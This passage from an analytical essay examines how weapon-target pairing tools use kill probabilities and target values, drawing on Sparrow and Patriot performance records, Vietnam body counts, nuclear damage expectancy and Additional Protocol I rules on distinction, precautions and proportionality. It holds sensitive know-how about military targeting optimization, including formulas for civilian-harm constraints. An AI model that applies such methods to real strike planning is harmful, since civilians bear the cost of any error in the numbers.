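Between June 1965 and September 1968, American pilots fired almost 600 air-to-air missiles in combat over Southeast Asia, and about one attempt in ten produced a kill. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), known as the Ault Report after the captain who led it, split the performance of the radar-guided Sparrow into stages. Multiplying the figures in each column gives the overall rate:

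| Stage | New missiles in tests | Fleet firings in the U.S. | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile and its control system work | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Motor fires | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Crew performs correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuze works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Overall | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Most of the drop happened before the missiles reached combat. The equipment was much less reliable in the fleet than in tests of new missiles. In combat, the crews' figure fell the most. Many missiles missed because pilots fired them at low altitude at small, turning fighters, using a control system set up for high-flying bombers on a steady course. The test figure may have been quite accurate for those bombers.

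*Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, reports that the Sparrow hit 27 times in 340 launches early in the war, or 8%. The Navy's 13% may differ because the sources covered different periods or counted different things, but both figures are far below 57%. The heat-seeking Sidewinder hit 29 times in 187 launches, or 16%. In the 1991 Gulf War, newer versions of the Sparrow and Sidewinder hit 51% and 67% of the time, respectively.

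Even the success rate the Patriot achieved in the Gulf War is in dispute. Hildreth reports that the Army described its prewar tests against missile targets as completely successful. Patriot crews then engaged about 44 Scuds. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) report in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* that the Army put the success rate at 96% in March 1991, cut it to 69% in May and settled on 59% in April 1992.

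Part of the dispute was over what counts as a kill. The Army counted a Scud that a Patriot had knocked off course, as long as it did no significant damage in the defended area. According to *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis's (1992) testimony to Congress for GAO, an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Davis also found that one of the Army's main sources assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead wherever nobody had reported damage, although some units had never looked for any. The Patriot's own records could not confirm a kill either. Its chief engineer told GAO that the system would record a kill even if the missile exploded at up to six times the required distance, with little or no chance of destroying the target. A later GAO review, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements and weaker evidence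 in another 16%.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis, two researchers at MIT, examined television crews' footage of 27 to 29 engagements and found no destroyed warheads. Experts consulted for GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) considered such footage unreliable, partly because of its poor image quality and lack of depth. A published rebuttal, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, argues that the pair's criteria virtually guaranteed a verdict of failure. Sullivan and colleagues, most of them from a panel of the American Physical Society, reviewed the method in detail, though not the tapes, and found most of the objections weak. They also noted that the footage shows at least 26 failures, while the Army's 59% success rate allows for only 18 in the whole war. That makes the Army's figure hard to believe, but it doesn't prove that the true rate was zero, because about a third of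 the engagements are missing from the footage.

All these percentages are per engagement, and crews typically fired two Patriots at each Scud. If the two missiles failed independently, even the Army's 59% would mean a Pk of only 0.36 per missile. Wilkening estimates the per-missile Pk at 0.09 to 0.25, possibly lower, and adds that designers of later interceptors expected 0.80 to 0.85.

The most recent public figures come from Ukraine. *Iskander*, published by the London think tank RUSI, cites data showing that Ukraine intercepted 227 of the 939 Iskander and Kinzhal missiles that Russia fired between September 2022 and 24 October 2025, or 24%. Firstpost, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, after Russia altered its missiles to dive steeply or swerve near the end of their flight. The rate was 35% by March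 2026, according to the German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung.

These rates are not kill probabilities, because they include missiles that nobody fired at, and EUISS, the European Union's security think tank, describes a major shortage of interceptors. Monthly figures also fluctuate. Still, September's fall came in a month with fewer Russian launches, so a change in the missiles' behaviour is a plausible cause. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* points out that the Western interceptors were designed with manoeuvring missiles in mind. An enemy can make a Pk obsolete even if it was accurate when calculated.

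The gap may be smaller for strikes on the ground, since buildings can't dodge as missiles and fighters can, but it is also harder to measure. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the Gulf War air campaign, found that many claims for the F-117 bomber, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify. Judging damage after a strike is also prone to error, as Gaver (1997) notes in *Probability models for battle damage assessment (simple shoot-look-shoot and beyond)*, and those errors affect any achieved kill rate.

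### When planners can rely on it

The best argument for Pk is that people can test it. The Navy's breakdown of the Sparrow showed where shots were failing, and the review recommended better maintenance, more reliable motors and more crew training. An inflated Pk is faulty data, which more realistic tests can correct if someone keeps records. The Army did not routinely run its Patriot units with data recorders, apparently because it feared they would cause malfunctions. No test of Pk will reveal the loss from hitting a school, because Pk does not measure that loss. Leaving it out of the objective is a specification problem even when every Pk is exact.

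Planners also use Pk to compare weapons, and a comparison can still be useful when the Pk values are quite wrong. Suppose every Pk in the two-target example is half what the planner believes. The planner's choice, the small weapon on A and the large one on B, then destroys 6.4 points. The best plan would now send both weapons to A and destroy 6.7, so the planner's choice is only slightly worse. Uneven errors do more harm. If only the small weapon's figures are twice the true values, the planner's choice destroys 8.8 points, while swapping the weapons would destroy 10.8. A program that searches for high scores also tends to favour weapons that the analysts have overrated.

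Many planners know the limits of Pk, as its defenders point out, and a weaponeer who explains a figure to a commander can pass the caveats on. But the caveats are easily lost when the figure goes into a table for someone else to use. The Army manager who compiled a spreadsheet of Patriot engagements during the Gulf War told GAO that it was meant only to keep colleagues up to date, not to analyze performance. In some entries, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The Patriot's project manager still used the spreadsheet as one of two main sources for a success rate of 70%.

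## Target value and the measure of success

Range tests and war records can show that a kill probability was too high, but no comparable evidence can correct a target value, because it expresses what someone wants from an attack. Planners enter both, and the program multiplies them as if they were the same kind of number.

### Where target values come from

In the U.S. Army, the process starts with the commander's aims. Intelligence officers list the *high-value targets*, the things an enemy commander most needs to carry out a plan. The staff then picks from these the *high-payoff targets*, whose loss would most help its own side's plan, and ranks them for each phase of the operation. The two lists can differ. An enemy that has to cross a river badly needs its bridging equipment, but a staff that wants the enemy to cross into an ambush will leave the equipment alone.

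The standard formula needs a numerical value for each target, which a ranked list doesn't supply. Experts can produce one by scoring each target on several criteria and combining the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they give a radar 9 for its importance to the enemy and 3 for how long it would take to replace, and give a fuel depot 5 and 8. A plain average puts the depot ahead, 6.5 to 6. If importance counts double, the same scores put the radar ahead, 7 to 6.

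Treating ranks as quantities is also a problem, because the standard formula gives sensible answers only if target values form a ratio scale. CSBA's *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* summarizes the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of measurement scales. On a ratio scale, such as length, 10 is twice 5. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, a higher number indicates more of something but not how much more. In the two-target example, where A is worth 10, the large weapon moves from B to A once B is worth less than 5. If a list only ranks A first and B second, B could be worth 6 or 4, so the best plan can't be determined from the list.

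The choice of zero point can also change the assignment. With A at 10 and B at 4, the large weapon goes to A. If another headquarters starts its scale five points higher, the same targets are worth 15 and 9, and the large weapon goes to B. Doubling both values does not change the assignment. CSBA concludes that measurement theory has little to offer anyone choosing a criterion. This seems right, because a planner can use the theory to work out what arithmetic a score allows, but not what the score should be.

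A commander who dislikes a recommended plan can also adjust the target values to get a different one. Entering 4.9 for B instead of 6 is enough to assign the large weapon to A. This isn't necessarily cheating, since the value is supposed to express the commander's judgment, and seeing the plan may clarify that judgment. But the number then records a decision the commander has already made, and someone who finds 4.9 in the file a week later may mistake it for an assessment of the building.

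### Two bridges over one river

The formula adds up the values of the targets a plan destroys. That works only if the value of destroying one target doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

Suppose two bridges cross a river and an enemy army can supply itself over either. Destroying both is worth 10, and destroying only one is worth nothing. A planner who has to give each bridge its own value might value each at 5. A fuel depot nearby is worth 4. The force has two missiles, each with a Pk of 0.5 against any of the three targets.

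| Plan | Score with each bridge worth 5 | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at each bridge | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| One at a bridge, one at the depot | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Both at one bridge | 3.75 | 0 |
| Both at the depot | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The best plan has the lowest score. With two missiles, both bridges fall only a quarter of the time, so aiming at them is a poor choice. It would become a good choice with more or better missiles.

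It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overstate a plan's value. If the supply road crosses two rivers, one after the other, destroying either bridge cuts the road, and destroying the second adds little. A program that sums the two bridges' values counts the same effect twice.

An experienced staff avoids both mistakes by thinking about the supply route as a whole, and a programmer can do the same by entering the pair of bridges as one compound target. But covering every interaction would require a value for each combination of targets that a plan might destroy. For 20 targets, that is 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575 numbers. No staff could supply them, so planners assign one number to each target and correct for the interactions they happen to notice. *Inadequacy of Cost Per "Kill" as Measure of Effectiveness* (1957) describes a similar problem in defence. It accepts cost per kill as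 a way to compare weapons that don't affect each other, but shows that the measure can mislead when weapons work together in one defensive system.

Values also change during a war. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal while enemy reinforcements are approaching it, worth little once they have crossed, and harmful when the attacker's own army needs to cross. A program that runs on last week's list can recommend destroying something the commander now wants intact. A staff can correct this faulty data by updating the list, but updates don't correct the additive formula, which is a fault in the objective.

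### Effects that rarely get a number

Military value covers only what an attack does to the fighting. Bombing a power station might shut down an air-defence network for a week, but it might also leave hospitals and water pumps without electricity for months, alienate an ally and burden a post-war government with the repairs. Planners rarely quantify these political, diplomatic and post-war effects, because they appear late, they depend on how other people react, and weighing them is usually the job of someone outside the targeting staff. Six RAND economists argued in a 1951 paper quoted by CSBA that a nation's political goals in war are usually "categorical and unamenable to numerical analysis".

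Governments mostly handle political effects by taking sensitive targets off the list or reserving the decision for a higher level. This protects only the places someone has thought of. When a program compares the remaining targets, it gives those effects no weight. Lawyers weigh expected civilian harm against "military advantage", which is a judgment about a particular attack, not a score from a list.

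Depending on the unit chosen, a harm may be left out or even counted as a gain. In a 1946 account of operations research that CSBA calls a classic, Philip Morse and George Kimball, two American scientists who had worked in the field for the U.S. Navy, considered how to compare an air raid on a city with an attack on shipping. They thought money was a dangerous unit because a building's price may have little to do with its importance to a country at war. They suggested counting the months of labour the enemy would need to replace its losses. They considered destroyed housing less important unless it made munitions workers less efficient. Under that measure, bombing people's homes counts either as a gain or as nothing.

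### Guns on merchant ships

Morse and Kimball also described a case in which changing the measure reversed the conclusion. Early in the Second World War, enemy aircraft were badly damaging British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. Arming the ships with anti-aircraft guns was the obvious remedy, but guns and trained crews were scarce. The gunners shot down the attacker in only about 4% of attacks, and officials argued for nearly a year over whether such a poor record justified the expense.

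Analysts then pointed out that the guns were there to protect the ships. They compared ships that had fired at their attackers with ships that had not. In low-level attacks, aircraft sank 25% of the ships that did not fire and 10% of those that did. Gunfire evidently spoiled the bombers' aim even when it hit nothing. The figures for dive-bombing showed the same pattern, and the ships kept their guns.

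The comparison was observational, so some of the gap may have come from how much warning crews had and not from the guns. A crew that had time to open fire may also have had time to turn the ship, and a crew caught by surprise could do neither. Morse and Kimball judged the guns worth their cost if they cut a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half. The figures show a cut of 60%, so a modest bias could mean that the true cut was no more than half. Even with that possible bias, the share of attackers shot down was the wrong measure of the guns' value.

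Counting ships saved is not enough either, because it leaves out the cost of saving them. In another wartime programme, the Allies fitted about 590 ships with anti-torpedo nets, hung from booms along the sides. The nets stopped 85% of one German torpedo type and 20% of another, and they covered about three-quarters of the hull, which worked out at 44% protection. Of the ships that submarines torpedoed, only ten had their nets in use, and analysts calculated that the nets had saved the equivalent of three and a half ships and their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, before maintenance, extra fuel and lost time, so the analysts recommended fitting no more. They could make this comparison because ships and nets both have a price, but civilian deaths and destroyed command posts have no such common unit.

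The merchant-ship question comes up again in a dispute over the Allied bombing of Germany. According to CSBA, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith judged the campaign mainly by how long it took to reduce German war production, which fell only late in the war. The historian Phillips O'Brien looks at the bombing's other effects. Germany put a third of its war effort into air defence, pulled fighters away from other fronts and lost its trained pilots before the Normandy landings. O'Brien calls the campaign "the war-winning failure". The two men disagree less about what happened than about which effects to count. Unlike the merchant-ship analysts, they have no comparison group, because nobody can observe the same war without the bombing.

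### Hitch and the criterion problem

Charles Hitch ran the economics division at RAND, a research organization that worked for the U.S. Air Force. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), he complained that analysts usually chose a criterion by taking the first plausible formula that came to mind. He argued that calculating the best plan under a wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question. In a later comment, *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, he agreed with the mathematician Bernard Koopman that the most common errors in operations research are in the choice of criterion.

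*Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953), a lecture based on Hitch's article, explains why the problem persists. Large organizations divide up their decisions because no leader can consider every option at once. This makes *suboptimization* unavoidable, meaning that levels below the top choose among the narrow range of options under their control. But each department then needs its own test, and it can keep improving by that test while making the whole organization do worse. The number of aircraft shot down was such a test for the gunners in the Mediterranean, and expected destroyed value is one for a planner told to maximize it over a given list of targets.

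McKean calls these tests "proximate" indicators, or proxies. Even efficiency depends on one. All the energy that goes into a steam engine comes out in some form, so every engine is 100% efficient until someone specifies which output is useful. McKean thought analysts had to choose the indicator themselves, since no client would give them a good one. In military practice, however, commanders are supposed to set the aims, so an analyst who turns those aims into a formula is in effect making some of the commander's decisions.

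RAND had just provided an example. According to CSBA, Edwin Paxson led a study, finished in 1950, of which bombs and bombers the Air Force should buy for an atomic war with the Soviet Union. The goal was to do the most damage in a first strike with a fixed budget and a fixed amount of nuclear material. The study compared more than 400,000 combinations, using ratios such as damage per pound of aircraft lost, and favored cheap turboprop bombers.

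The Air Force had already begun to order jets, and it rejected the advice. Critics of the study pointed out that it gave no credit for bombers that survived and could fly again, and that jets would do better under a larger budget. McKean later used two systems to illustrate the problem with measuring success by targets destroyed per dollar. One destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and the other destroys 200 for $50 billion. The first destroys 2.5 times as many targets per dollar, but it might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively".

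CSBA thinks the Air Force was right, and notes that the service's B-52 jets are still flying. The study's criteria caused only some of its trouble. Its budget assumption was reasonable until the Korean War more than tripled American defence spending. It also had bad data. Its model gave a fighter in a certain position a 60% chance of shooting down a bomber, while the Second World War figure was 2%. Better forecasts and data would have improved the recommendation, but the ratios would still have left out how much damage the whole force could do and what it could do after the first day.

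A later RAND study suggests that analysts can find good criteria if they take time over them. The Air Force asked Albert Wohlstetter where to put its overseas bomber bases. His team came to judge basing plans by how many bombers would survive a surprise attack and still be able to strike back. By that test, the best plan was to keep the bombers in the United States and use foreign bases only for refuelling. The change saved about $1 billion in planned construction. The team spent about three years on the work and gave the Air Force some 92 briefings, and nobody can give that much thought to the values on a daily target list.

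### Damage expectancy and the missing fires

American nuclear planners judged their plans by *damage expectancy*, the chance that a weapon will do the required damage to its target once everything that could go wrong beforehand is taken into account. It is a product of four probabilities:

$$DE = P_{\text{survives}} \times P_{\text{works}} \times P_{\text{gets through}} \times P_{\text{damages}}.$$

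The weapon has to survive an enemy attack on its base, work, get past the defences and damage the target. If one weapon falls short of the level the plan demands, the planner assigns another. The measure of success therefore affects how many weapons a country believes it needs.

For decades, planners calculated the last factor from blast alone. In *Whole World on Fire*, the Stanford researcher Lynn Eden found that war plans ignored the fires that nuclear explosions start, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima. As a result, Eden argues, the United States underestimated the damage its weapons would do and built far more of them than its own plans required.

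Suppose a weapon has a 0.8 chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 0.5 chance of destroying the target by blast, so its damage expectancy is 0.4. If the plan requires a combined damage expectancy of at least 0.8 and weapons fail independently, the target needs four weapons, which give 0.87. If fire raises the chance of destruction to 0.9, each weapon's damage expectancy is 0.72, and two weapons are enough, giving 0.92.

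The size of the error is less certain. FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes Eden as writing that a firestorm "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage". Taken literally, that means fire would damage an area 4 to 25 times as large as blast would. Other accounts of the book apply the factor of two to five to lethality, which is a smaller claim.

The physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005), in a hostile review also titled *Whole World on Fire*, disputes both Eden's physics and the motive Eden attributes to officials. Eden's opening example has a bomb exploding at ground level, which reduces the reach of the blast and makes fire look more important than it would be in a strike a planner would choose. Zimmerman adds that blast damaged a much larger area than fire did at Hiroshima. He also accuses Eden of alleging a conspiracy to hide the effects of fire, where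 he sees only overworked officials and inertia. No one had a reliable method for calculating mass fires until the 1980s.

Eden and Zimmerman seem closer on motive than the review suggests. Eden attributes the omission of fire to organizations that concentrated on what they already did well, which included predicting blast. That is also a form of inertia. Both accept that planners chose weapons on the basis of blast. Zimmerman's explanation does not fully explain the omission after the 1980s, when methods for predicting fire existed. Eden reports that fire was nearly included in the war plans in the early 1990s but was left out.

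Planners who could not calculate the effect of fire effectively set it to zero, although they knew it was larger. This is partly a data problem, which a better model of fire would correct. But damage expectancy would still contain no term for the people living around the target. Because the blast calculations left out fire, anyone who used them to estimate casualties missed many of these people's deaths. Including fire would have raised the score of every plan that burned a city along with its target.

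### The body count

American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to show them who was winning. General William Westmoreland pursued attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, American leaders set a goal of reaching that point by the end of the year. Units reported the number of enemy dead after each fight, and the total became the best-known statistic of the war. In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Lyndon Johnson that enemy losses appeared to have overtaken replacements in most of the country. Nine months later, about 80,000 enemy troops attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

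The body counts were unreliable. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 61% of those who answered said that units often inflated the count (*The War Managers*, 1977). But even an accurate count would have misled commanders. Alain Enthoven's systems analysts at the Pentagon found that the enemy started most of the fighting, so it could hold down its losses by avoiding battle. A rising count might mean that the enemy was running out of soldiers, or that it had enough to fight more often.

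The body count also gave officers a reason not to ask who the dead were. During Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the U.S. 9th Infantry Division reported killing about 10,900 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. Its commander, Julian Ewell, had pressed subordinates hard for kills. The Army's inspector general later estimated that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The division's defenders replied that many guerrillas carried no weapons, and that helicopters killed many others at night where nobody could search the bodies. If the inspector general was roughly right, the body count was worse than a measure that ignores civilian deaths, as the standard assignment formula does, because it counted them as progress.

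Historians disagree about how much of the civilian killing the body count explains. In *Kill Anything That Moves* (2013), Nick Turse treats pressure to produce a high body count as a main cause of civilian killing on a vast scale. Gary Kulik and Peter Zinoman have answered that Turse generalizes too freely from selected cases. Attrition was also a deliberate policy, and heavy use of artillery and bombing in populated areas would have killed many civilians however the Army measured success.

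Gregory Daddis's *No Sure Victory* (2011) questions whether the body count dominated. Westmoreland's headquarters collected many other indicators, including security ratings for thousands of hamlets, and Daddis argues that it never worked out which ones showed progress. On this view, the Army's main problem was that it had no agreed objective, and the body count stood out because it was simple and was reported daily.

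Lewis Sorley, in *A Better War*, credits Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland in mid-1968, with judging success by the security of villagers instead of the body count. Other historians, including Andrew Birtle, see much more continuity between the two commanders. Speedy Express supports their view, because Ewell's division ran the operation under Abrams. Headquarters may have adopted a new measure while officers in the field still expected to be judged by the old one.

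## What the law requires when a weapon is chosen

Commanders decide what a target is worth, but international law limits what they may do to destroy it. Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Diplomats wrote it for human readers, using words like "feasible" and "excessive". To make a pairing tool follow these rules, a programmer has to turn each one into a constraint or a term in the objective, which loses some of the rule's meaning.

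### The rules and the states they bind

The table lists the articles most directly relevant to pairing. The last column gives the matching rule in a 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), following The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

| Article | What the attacker must do | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 48 and 52 | Attack only military objectives | 7 and 8 |
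| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | 16 |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm | 17 |
| 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | 14 and 18 |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break these rules | 19 |
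| 57(3) | Where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | 21 |

The ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". On its face, this definition covers an interceptor fired at an incoming missile as well as a bomb dropped on a building, so missile-defence models are not exempt.

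By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined, so the treaty did not bind any of the three in the 2026 war in Iran. Customary law still bound them, because it also applies to states outside the treaty. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it because they believe the law obliges them to. Distinction has the strongest standing. As Dinstein notes in *Legitimate Military Objectives*, the International Court of Justice called it "intransgressible" in 1996.

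The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as general duties, but it disputes some details. In November 2006 it told the ICRC that the ICRC's study of customary law relied too heavily on military manuals, non-binding UN resolutions and the ICRC's own statements, and too little on what armed forces do in operations. During the 1991 Gulf War, the U.S. Army denied that Article 57(3) is customary law and said that an attacker may choose the target that endangers civilians least if the mission and the risk allow. At a round table held by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), an Israeli military speaker divided Article 57 into seven duties and described disagreement over how closely customary law matches them.

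Article 52(3) requires an attacker who doubts whether a place such as a house or a school is civilian to presume that it is. The US Department of Defense's 2015 Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption. In July 2023 the department revised the Manual to describe a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

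The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes the revised Manual as also referring to obligations "to seek to reduce the risk" of incidental harm, where the treaty has "minimizing". The drafters may have intended no difference, but a programmer would have to choose which wording to implement. In the invented list of options for the command post, the bomb would kill an estimated six civilians, the artillery three and the missiles one. Choosing the artillery instead of the bomb would reduce the harm, but only choosing the missiles would minimize it.

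### Distinction under uncertainty

Distinction looks like the easiest rule to translate. If the program knew which targets were lawful, it could set the number of weapons sent to all the others at zero. It only has evidence, though, so the nearest equivalent is

$$x_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{unless} \quad P(\,j \text{ is a military objective} \mid \text{evidence}\,) \ge \tau,$$

where τ is a required level of certainty.

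This kind of constraint protects civilians better than a penalty for hitting the wrong building. In the earlier example of a building with an 80% chance of being a command post and a 20% chance of being a school, the penalty brought the strike's score to −1.8. If the command post's value rose from 10 to 20, the score would rise to 5.4 and the program would recommend the strike. If τ is 95%, the strike stays off the list however valuable the command post is.

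Neither the treaty nor customary law gives a value for τ. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a fixed threshold of being "certain enough", and they offer a different approach. With any fixed percentage below 100%, the expected number of mistakes also grows with the number of strikes. If every target is exactly 95% certain, a force that strikes a thousand targets should expect 50 mistakes.

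The formula also uses only the evidence already collected, whereas Article 57 requires the attacker to look for more. Suppose analysts are 96% sure that a building is a military target, and another hour of drone footage would settle the question. A program with a 95% threshold would approve the target at once, but the law requires the attacker to get the footage first if waiting is feasible.

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and establishing which particular person or object the attack will hit. A probability can summarize the results of the first two reasonably well. Legal classification is harder to express that way because it isn't a fixed property that a sensor can detect. Under Article 52, an object must make an effective contribution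 to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge can meet that test while enemy troops are driving towards it and fail it a week later, even if the bridge itself hasn't changed.

The same group of rules also restricts pairings directly. Article 51 prohibits weapons that the attacker can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the attacker can't limit as the treaty requires. It also prohibits bombarding a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were one target. Suppose three enemy posts stand in different streets, and a program can assign either three small missiles or a single barrage across the whole district. If the barrage costs less, it may score higher under an objective function that subtracts cost from value destroyed. The designer would have to rule it out explicitly,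 and the program would need a way to distinguish separate targets.

### Choosing the least harmful weapon

The duty to take precautions in the choice of weapon looks like a minimization problem. For target *j*,

$$\min_{i \in F_j} h_{ij},$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the civilian harm the staff expects from option *i*, and $F_j$ is the set of feasible options. An option includes a method as well as a weapon. The Tripoli target card with an estimate of 250 casualties by day and 12 by night gives two options for a single bomb.

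This duty applies even if the strike is proportionate. Suppose the commander and the lawyers agree that six civilian deaths would not be excessive for disabling the brigade's command post. The large bomb then passes the proportionality test. But if the small missiles are also feasible, the attacker must use them, because they would disable the post with one expected death. As Gisel writes in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the report of a 2016 expert meeting, incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker has taken all feasible precautions *and* the expected harm is not excessive. A program that screens out disproportionate plans and then maximizes destroyed value among the rest enforces only the second condition, so it would pick the bomb for its higher kill probability.

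Most of the difficulty lies in defining $F_j$. Without a minimum military effect, the least harmful option is always to fire nothing, so the designer has to set one. If the minimum is a kill probability of 80%, the missiles qualify and the expected harm is one death, but at 85% only the bomb qualifies and the expected harm is six deaths. Someone who chooses 85% for purely military reasons therefore also determines the expected harm to civilians.

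The ICRC's *Precautions in attack* lists considerations that can affect what is feasible, including the target's importance and urgency, the range and accuracy of the available weapons, how close civilians are, and the safety of the attacker's own forces. Some could be written as constraints. If the command post will move in five hours, for example, missiles that take eight hours would be excluded. Others are matters of degree, and the ICRC acknowledges that states often disagree about them. Queguiner argues that the rules are still clear standards of conduct, with flexible wording that allows for honest mistakes. People can work with such a standard because they can explain afterwards why they thought an alternative was impractical, but a program's designers have to define what counts as feasible before it runs.

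The ICRC list also includes the need to keep certain weapons for future targets that are more important or more dangerous to civilians. This is a point on which optimization could help. Suppose a force has one precise missile and one bomb for two targets that it will attack in turn:

| | Expected deaths with the missile | Expected deaths with the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, attacked first | 1 | 2 |
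| Depot next to flats, attacked second | 1 | 9 |

A staff that minimizes harm one strike at a time uses the missile on the warehouse and is left with the bomb for the depot, for a total of 10 expected deaths. Saving the missile for the depot reduces the total to 3. A program that optimizes over both targets can easily find this plan, provided its objective accounts for civilian harm.

### Weighing harm against advantage

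Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An obvious formula is

$$h(x) \le k \cdot a(x),$$

where *h* is the expected harm from plan *x*, *a* is its expected military advantage, and *k* is the amount of harm that each unit of advantage can justify.

*h* and *a* have no common unit. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes prosecutor, quoted by Gisel, described the comparison as one "between unlike quantities and values". The Israeli military's manual states that no set formula exists. Harm also has several parts, since the rule covers deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects and any combination of these. A programmer who counts only deaths therefore leaves out part of the rule, but adding damaged homes to the count requires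 an exchange rate between homes and deaths.

Target values from a planning list are a poor substitute for *a*, partly because their units are arbitrary. If one headquarters scores its targets out of 10 and another scores them out of 100, the same *k* allows the second to kill ten times as many civilians in a strike on the same building.

A straight-line formula also implies that a large enough advantage justifies any number of deaths. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty rejects this and says that incidental losses should never be extensive. Many military lawyers reply that the rule prohibits only excessive harm, and that extensive harm might not be excessive if the advantage is great enough. Under the ICRC's reading, the program needs an absolute cap on incidental losses as well as a ratio.

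Even with agreed numbers, the formula would permit some pointless harm. Suppose a target is worth 10 points, each missile has a 0.8 probability of destroying it and is expected to kill one civilian, and *k* is one death for every four points. Two missiles destroy 9.6 points on average, which would justify 2.4 deaths, so the formula permits the expected two. But the second missile adds only 1.6 points, enough to justify 0.4 deaths, and is expected to cause one. The pair passes because the first missile justifies two deaths and is expected to cause only one. The precautions rule would prevent this if the attacker could feasibly wait to see whether the first missile worked.

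The war crime of launching a disproportionate attack is narrower than the prohibition on such attacks. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must show that the attacker knew the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. A force that programmed this criminal standard as its constraint would allow attacks that are unlawful but not crimes under the Statute.

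The rule still settles some cases. The 1987 commentary accepts that some cases leave room for hesitation, and says civilians' interests should prevail in them, but it maintains that others leave no doubt. For example, flattening an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry is clearly unlawful, even without a value for *k*. A program could enforce a constraint against such extreme cases, but most of the hard decisions would remain.

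### Calling off an attack or changing the target

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after approval, so a tool would need to repeat its checks as information arrives. A plan that met every constraint when staff scheduled it in the 72-hour air tasking cycle may no longer meet them all if a bus stops outside the target building.

This duty also gives some weapons an advantage that a harm estimate can miss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 20 civilians will walk into the area after launch. A rocket that nobody can redirect adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 expected deaths. A missile that the crew can steer into an empty field adds almost none, as long as someone is watching the area. If the estimate leaves out people who arrive after launch, the two weapons look equally safe.

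Article 57(3) concerns the choice between targets. Suppose an attacker wants to stop supply trains and could destroy either a station in a town or a stretch of track outside it. If destroying either would bring a similar military advantage, the treaty requires the attacker to choose the track. The rule resembles a tie-breaker in a program that finds the targets with nearly the highest advantage and picks the one with the lowest expected harm.

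"Similar" needs a definition, and small differences can add up. Suppose the program treats targets within one point of each other as similar, and three targets have advantages of 10, 9 and 8 and expected deaths of 5, 3 and 1. If the program compares neighbouring targets, it moves from the first to the second and then to the third, although 10 and 8 are not similar under its definition. If it compares every target with the one that has the greatest advantage, it stops at the second. A larger problem is that the standard assignment formula adds up target values, so a program with enough weapons assigns them to both the station and the track, and the tie-breaker never applies.

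### One attack or a whole campaign

Lawyers generally judge proportionality attack by attack. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) criticizes Israeli experts for weighing civilian harm against the survival of the state, which would outweigh almost any harm. The law requires weighing civilian harm against a concrete advantage, such as the destruction of a tank.

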